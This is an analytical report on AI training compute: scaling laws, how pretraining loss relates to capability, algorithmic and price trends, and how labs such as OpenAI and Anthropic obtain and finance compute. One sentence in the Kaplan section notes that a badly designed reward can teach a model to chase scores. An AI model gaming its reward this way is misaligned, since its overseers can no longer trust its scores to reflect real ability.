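Few leading laboratories now disclose how much compute their models used. In 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 100-day run on all of Colossus 2 at 40 percent utilization would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would also have reached about that size by the end of 2026. The hardware needed to continue the trend therefore exists, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used it for a single run.

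When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its performance on benchmarks. The estimate can be too high if the model performed well because of better algorithms or training data. The hardware data are also incomplete. Pilz and colleagues studied supercomputers that made up only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and their dataset included the machines used for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

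A laboratory's total compute can also grow much faster than its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The power its computers drew rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, about 80 percent of the growth therefore came from running more hardware and 20 percent from getting more computing out of each watt.

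The decomposition covers only final training runs, which used less than half of OpenAI's compute in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025 the company used about half of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. In 2024 research and training took a larger share, but most of that went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

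## What does ten or a hundred times more compute buy in capability?

More compute reliably makes a language model better at predicting text. Researchers can forecast this improvement quite accurately from smaller models, but are much worse at forecasting which tasks the improved model will be able to do.

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. As the model reads text it has not seen before, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. If that probability is one in seven, the loss is ln 7, or 1.95. Researchers also call the average loss over a long text log-perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

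### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, data and training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls along smooth curves, some of them spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

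**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

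Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)), where C is the training compute. Putting these into the formula gives

**L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.15)**

Ten times more compute therefore leaves about 70 percent of the reducible loss, and a hundred times more leaves about half.

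The constants later needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The published uncertainty was also implausibly small, since such precision would have taken more than 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For Chinchilla's compute, this moves the optimum from about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens to 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what the Chinchilla team used.

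| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss, original constants | Total loss | Reducible loss, corrected constants | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.10 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1.81 | 0.07 | 1.89 |

With either set of constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 4 to 6 percent.

### What a lower loss is worth

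A small improvement in prediction can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of steps completes a 200-step task 13 percent of the time and a 500-step task 0.7 percent of the time. If it makes half as many mistakes, those rates rise to 37 and 8 percent. The average loss also doesn't show where the model improved. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model that gets much better at the few that depend on following an argument may lower its average loss only slightly.

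But the improvement in predicting text may also come from tokens that don't matter for the task, such as names or the layout of computer code. A multiple-choice score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the particular wrong answers listed, and a model that predicts text better may give the wrong answers a higher probability too.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a part of the company's code that it uses only for testing. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that such abilities would appear at those values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what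 they will be.

OpenAI does not know the value of E for this code, so it is hard to estimate how much more compute would produce the same drop in loss, from 0.91 to 0.76. If E is 0.3, the reducible loss fell by a quarter, which is equivalent to about six times more compute under the original Chinchilla exponent. If E is 0.6, it fell by almost half, which is equivalent to more than 70 times more compute under the same exponent. The exponent may also be different for code. Pachocki expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models' loss approaches E.

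### Why the loss can miss large gains

Pachocki proposed that AI companies use the loss, along with other measurements, to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but the loss doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

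Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
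| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal setup but tested OpenAI's models as the public gets them.

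GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Even among Anthropic's 2026 models, the score gained for a given drop in loss varies. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell three times as much, but the score rose by only 2 points.

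Kaplan also objects that if the loss became a limit, a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers do not pay for a low loss. A limit might also push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores.

The two measures also show different rates of recent progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The capability index did not speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's later hypothesis that models may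 differ in how well they use additional output tokens. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mostly to long-term investment in research and compute but does not separate the two, so the curve cannot show how much of the fall came from additional compute alone.

GPT-4.5 was a scale-up without the newer methods. It had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but many people found it disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI estimates that it improved on GPT-4.5 by about as much as leading models typically improve in a year.

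### Will a small result hold at scale?

A project with a promising new method can test it in small training runs of increasing size before paying for a large one. Suppose the final run will use 10^26 FLOP. The team trains models with both the old and new methods at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, tuning the settings at each size. For each method, the three runs together use about 1 percent of the final run's compute. The team then works out how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one's loss.

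If the old method needs twice as much compute as the new one at every size tested, the advantage will probably survive at 10^26 FLOP. If it needs 2, 1.7 and then 1.45 times as much as size increases, the advantage is fading, and two steps further up the new method would save only about 4 percent. A team that had tested only the smallest size would have expected the new method to halve the compute it needed.

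OpenAI used such a ladder for GPT-4. According to the "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But OpenAI still found some abilities hard to predict. On a test of judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

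Extrapolating the loss itself can also give wrong answers. Kaplan and McCandlish's 2020 paper advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model more than five times larger but to use less than twice as much text. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a model a quarter the size on nearly five times as much text, and it scored about 68 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the 2020 advice was wrong partly because the team had not adjusted its training settings to the length of each run.

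The advantage of better optimizers has shrunk as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared newer optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. This is consistent with Nvidia's finding that Muon can use larger batches, because larger batches save steps but not necessarily compute.

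The ladder is least helpful for a method that does nothing at small scale. The team can't learn from small runs whether a hundred times more compute would make the method work, so it has to risk the larger run or give up the idea.

### Spending compute after pretraining

A project can also use its compute for reinforcement learning, for longer reasoning before each answer, or for many attempts at the same problem. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss.

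When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used another order of magnitude more compute for both reinforcement learning training and reasoning. The score rose by 6.5 points from o1 to o3, compared with 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1. The first use of the new method raised the score more than the later scale-up did, even though OpenAI surely also improved the method between o1 and o3.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that they caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that limits the resources a model can use. This is what one would expect if much of the acceleration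 came from using more compute on each answer.

A model can solve more problems when it is given more attempts at each one. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that in a December 2024 test o3 solved 75.7 percent of them with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5 percent with 1,024. The second run used about 170 times as much compute and failed on roughly half as many puzzles.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with the prices of AI models from April 2024 to November 2025. It fits scores to release dates and to the cost of running each benchmark, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table applies the paper's coefficients to a model that scores 50 percent.

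| Benchmark | Score at 10 times the price | Score at 100 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 64% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67% | 81% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 82% | 95% |

These are differences between models available at the same time, and the expensive ones are often larger as well as slower to answer, so giving a single model a hundred times more reasoning may improve its performance less. The SWE-bench figures are based on only 13 data points.

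With price held constant, progress was about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond, 19 percent slower on SWE-bench and 15 percent slower on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming gained more from reinforcement learning, which raises scores without directly making each answer more expensive.

### How much comes from software

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, close to the threefold rate Epoch AI uses to estimate the longest sensible training run.

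Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of using a model to reach a fixed benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They estimated how much hardware contributed to this fall from the price trend for AI chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, helped them separate technical progress from the effect of competition, because companies that offer the same model cannot charge much more than it costs to run.

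| Source of the yearly price fall | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Product of the three | 5.3 | 11.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 21 percent of the fall on GPQA-Diamond and 15 percent on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware costs fall 30 percent a year, which multiplies performance per dollar by 1.43. But in the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rises about 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor on GPQA-Diamond to 3.5, and using the newer 49 percent rate would lower it to 3.1, so the choice makes little difference.

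Which models are included matters much more. Among all open-weight models, including poor value ones, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone should have achieved. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because developers often aim for other qualities, such as speed. They also compare their threefold annual rate with a 3.1-fold algorithmic gain from a study of energy efficiency, but that gain took from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year.

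The "algorithms" row is what remains after accounting for the other two rows, and it includes better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's answers. Some of the savings therefore depend on someone having already trained the larger model.

Better algorithms shorten the lead that a project gains by spending more. On a constant budget, a hundredfold gain from cheaper hardware alone takes 11.3 years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a dollar's worth of training becomes 4.5 times as effective each year, and the same gain takes only 3.1 years. For running models, estimated price trends imply a wait of about two to three years. These shorter waits assume that the poorer project can also use the new algorithms.

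The best results nevertheless keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, a new record costs ten times as much as the last one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle running o3 with 1,024 attempts at each.

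Anthropic has advanced the frontier without the largest training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. McCandlish also said that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

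A project still needs more than a small cluster to compete. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A project that rented only enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run would have no capacity left to find the algorithms that make such a run competitive.

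## How does a funded project get a hundred times more compute?

A small project with enough money can rent a hundred times more compute within months. The leading laboratories have needed about three years or more, because no supplier has a hundred times their present capacity idle. The table lists the main routes from fastest to slowest, with figures from recent cases.

| Route | Scale | Delay | Price | Commitment |
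|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the lab's own chips to one run | Up to about 10 times its usual final training runs | Days or weeks | Lost experiments and slower service | None |
| Renting cloud capacity | Hundreds to tens of thousands of chips | Hours to a few months | About $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour | Hours to months |
| Leasing a finished cluster | More than 200,000 chips | About a month | Over $1 billion a month | About six months at least |
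| Signing multi-year contracts | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 12 to 18 months | Often more than $100 billion in total | 5 to 10 years |
| Building | Up to 1 gigawatt or more | Four months to several years | About $38 billion per gigawatt | The life of the site |

### Moving chips the lab already has

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, for generating training data and for models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of that compute went to the final runs behind released models. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they took total research spending from stock-market filings and worked out the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute.

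| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Increase if all of it went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4-fold |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1-fold |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4-fold |

The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million to train.

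The last column is one divided by the share, and it assumes that the company stops running experiments for a whole year. In three months, OpenAI's research chips could have done only about 2.6 times as much computation as all its final runs of 2024. Chips do fewer operations per dollar in experiments than in final runs, because they sit idle between jobs and some jobs fail. This does not change the calculation much, since chips moved to a final run would be as busy as the others in that run.

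A lab can also take chips away from its customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Moving the rest to research would therefore increase research compute by at most about half. If Anthropic's final training runs take the same share of research spending as OpenAI's did, using every chip for final runs would give those runs about 16 times as much compute. Anthropic would lose its revenue, which was $16.3 billion in those six months.

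Even a 16-fold increase is optimistic, because a lab's chips are in different places and often of different kinds. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 cluster to its other data centers, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Moving chips is quickest for work that can be split into separate jobs, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents.

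### Renting from a cloud

A small project can rent enough chips from a cloud provider. Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3 per hour for an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At those prices and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million to $2 million and needs about 290 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $105 million to $210 million and needs about 29,000 chips. Many technology companies could pay that, though 29,000 chips with fast connections between them are much harder to find than 290.

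Another hundredfold increase would take 2.9 million chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all its work, probably more compute than any other lab.

If the cloud company has to install new chips first, the project waits longer. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

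Large labs rent compute short-term to fill gaps in capacity. When demand for its Claude models outgrew its supply of compute in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### The lease of Colossus 1

Anthropic also leased all of Colossus 1, one of the world's largest clusters. It announced on May 6, 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that within the month it would use the cluster's full capacity of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at 276,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers.

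The cluster was available because SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2. Colossus 1 contains three kinds of Nvidia chips, and *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* (Tom's Hardware) suggests that this mix made it poorly suited to training SpaceX's Grok models. The mix mattered less to Anthropic, which wanted the cluster mainly to serve customers, because that work divides easily among separate groups of chips.

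Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips in Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. That is about $5.30 per chip per hour. If the roughly 105,000 chips at Colossus 2 are each as fast as 2.3 H100s, the price is about $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour, slightly above the range Denain and Wu use. Colossus 1's share of the rent would then be about $8 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the cost of the cluster at $12.9 billion, so the rent would cover that cost in about 19 months, before running costs.

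The first version of the lease gave Anthropic little security, because either company could end it with 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point" (NDTV, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). By October the companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or up to $120.5 billion in total. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that neither side can now give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

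Colossus 1 would have increased the compute of a project with 3,000 H100s nearly a hundredfold in about a month. Anthropic already had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1, the world's largest cluster in early 2025, increased its capacity by less than a quarter.

### Long contracts and new buildings

Anthropic gets most of its compute through contracts it signs 12 to 18 months before it needs the capacity. The table shows the largest contracts in its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, as Tom's Hardware reported them.

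| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, with more capacity from 2027 | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
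| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

In a later version of the filing, Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895 billion, of which $70 billion is due within a year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that about 80 percent of an earlier total of $518 billion either could not be canceled or would be owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. A project that signs such contracts is betting that its success will last, because it will owe most of the money even if demand falls.

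Building a data center is usually slower still. The largest sites take years to build, according to Tom's Hardware. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Construction can be much faster, though. xAI began converting a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 in late April 2024 and had 100,000 H100s installed by early September, at a cost of about $5.3 billion. Few projects can find both a suitable building and that much money.

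### Did GPT-3 set off a hundredfold jump?

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, the researcher Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that its success would trigger "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like" within months.

Jones's case was mostly about money. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital projects, so a $1 billion language model would have taken about 1 percent of that. Jones also thought that buying cheaper chips and using their matrix circuits could provide more than ten times as much compute per dollar.

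He considered several obstacles. Connecting 500,000 chips might be far harder than connecting 500, and new training methods for such clusters might take more than a few months to test. The chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, so a project a hundred times larger would need a whole quarter's supply.

OpenAI's scaling laws also predicted that the trend would break down near 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, about three times the roughly 3,600 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations per second. Jones suspected that the limit came from the short passages in the experiments and that longer passages would move it.

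Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run a hundred times larger needs 3.14 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates in the table come from *Compute-intensive models*, part of Epoch AI's model data.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 | Months after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 159 | 40 |
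| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,480 | 55 |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first model to pass the hundredfold mark, more than three years after the prediction. The estimate of its training compute is imprecise, and if the true figure is over 37 percent lower, the mark was passed later, though Grok-3 had exceeded it many times over by February 2025. Training ends some months before release, but even counting from then, the prediction missed the 18 months that Jones later gave as the longest reading of "months".

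From GPT-3 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, the same as the trend for the ten largest models since 2018, so GPT-3 did not cause a visible acceleration. Jones was right that companies could afford such runs, which came much sooner than cheaper chips alone would have allowed. On a constant budget, a hundredfold increase in compute takes 11 to 16 years.

Nine months after the essay, Jones called it "shrill". He still believed that far larger budgets were possible, but said that convincing the people who controlled them was "apparently much harder than I thought". One commenter had argued from the start that Google's two AI laboratories had the money but did not believe that simple methods would keep improving with scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla, published in 2022, used less than twice as much compute as GPT-3.

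This counts against Grace's expectation that developers will already be using any hardware that is cheap and helpful. It also suggests that an overhang may not disappear suddenly, because the doubts that left the hardware unused can persist after the first success. The delay probably had other causes besides disbelief, since the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, and somebody had to build the cluster and learn to train on it.

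### OpenAI after ChatGPT

OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. It reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion one year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

The power that OpenAI's data centers drew roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, while their computing capacity roughly quadrupled. OpenAI rented nearly all of this capacity, at first mainly from Microsoft and later also from several other cloud companies.

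Investors paid for part of this growth. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than its annualized revenue as of that August. It plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026 and expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and each gigawatt supplies as much compute as in 2025, OpenAI will have about 107 times as much computing capacity as in late 2023. The hundredfold increase would then have taken at most four years, ending about five years after ChatGPT's release.

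### Anthropic's rise in spending

Anthropic has already increased its compute spending almost a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| Period | Compute spending at a yearly rate | Relative to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | 1 |
| First half of 2025 | $4.7 billion | 11 |
| First half of 2026 | $17.9 billion | 41 |
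| Third quarter of 2026 | Almost $40 billion | 92 |

That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on compute, so investors had to cover the difference. A year later, its revenue had grown 14-fold, and it spent only 55 percent of that revenue on compute.

Separating the effect of money from that of cheaper chips requires an estimate of how fast compute per dollar improves over the 3.1 years from mid-2023 to mid-August 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter uses a long-term rate of about 30 percent a year, while its estimate for recent chips is 49 percent.

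| Yearly gain in compute per dollar | Factor from spending | Factor from cheaper chips | Growth in compute | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92 | 2.3 | 210 | 85% |
| 49% | 92 | 3.5 | 320 | 78% |

The shares are again on a logarithmic scale. If Anthropic's budget had stayed at its 2023 level, its compute would have grown only two- to fourfold. OpenAI's figures provide a rough check on the method. Its spending grew about threefold a year and its capacity about fourfold, which implies that its compute per dollar rose nearly 40 percent a year.

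The true share from spending may be higher for Anthropic because it rents most of its chips. It benefits from better price-performance only if suppliers pass on the savings, and rental prices rose in 2026.

### How lenders paid for $34.5 billion of chips

In November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026. About $34.5 billion of the debt was for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.

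A company that exists only for this deal, rather than Anthropic itself, borrows this money from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

If Anthropic's rent has to repay the whole debt, it will average $6.9 billion a year before interest. That equaled most of Anthropic's yearly revenue when it announced the plan, so lenders wanted more security than its promise to pay. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs and profits when they sell, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt.

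| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Suppose the special-purpose company still owes $25 billion on the guaranteed debt and the racks sell for $10 billion. The guaranteed lenders receive the $10 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $15 billion. The B lenders get nothing from the sale, which is why they charge more. Broadcom's total payments cannot exceed a reported $29 billion.

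If the A2 lenders had charged the B rate, interest on the full amount would have been $660 million a year higher. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

The lenders release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion each over a little more than a year. The special-purpose company therefore never owes much more than it has spent on equipment the lenders could claim. Epoch AI expects the company to have borrowed about $24 billion by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced the plan.

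The buildings are financed separately. Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to provide 1.43 gigawatts for computers. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf promised to finish the buildings, and Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Using several developers who already had land, permits and power connections let Anthropic prepare the sites at the same time.

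In 2020, Jones found people who controlled large budgets hard to convince. By early 2026, investors were willing to lend tens of billions of dollars to a company with a short record, but they wanted a richer company to share the risk on most of that money. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee.

### How much can one success add in a year?

You and Bye suggest that Anthropic's coding agents crossed an important threshold around the release of its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue rate more than tripled in the next quarter, and it leased Colossus 1 within about six months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at almost six times that rate, though part of the increase came from contracts it had signed before the agents' success.

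A sixfold rise in about a year is very fast for a company of that size, but far short of a hundredfold one. OpenAI and Anthropic reached larger multiples by growing this quickly for several years in a row, and each year's results helped pay for the next. A project that starts with a few hundred chips can move faster because a cloud company or the owner of one finished cluster can supply everything it needs.

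OpenAI and Anthropic are the field's greatest commercial successes, so their growth is a poor guide to what an ordinary project can raise. MiniMax released competitive models and went public, but its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $53 million. Increasing its research compute a hundredfold would cost about $14 billion a year, nearly as much as OpenAI spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

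## What stops a project from buying all the compute it can pay for?

A project with plenty of money can get more compute by ordering new chips, which takes time, or by outbidding other users for existing ones. In 2026 manufacturers could not keep up with orders, so large buyers reserved supplies years ahead and drove up the price of renting existing chips.

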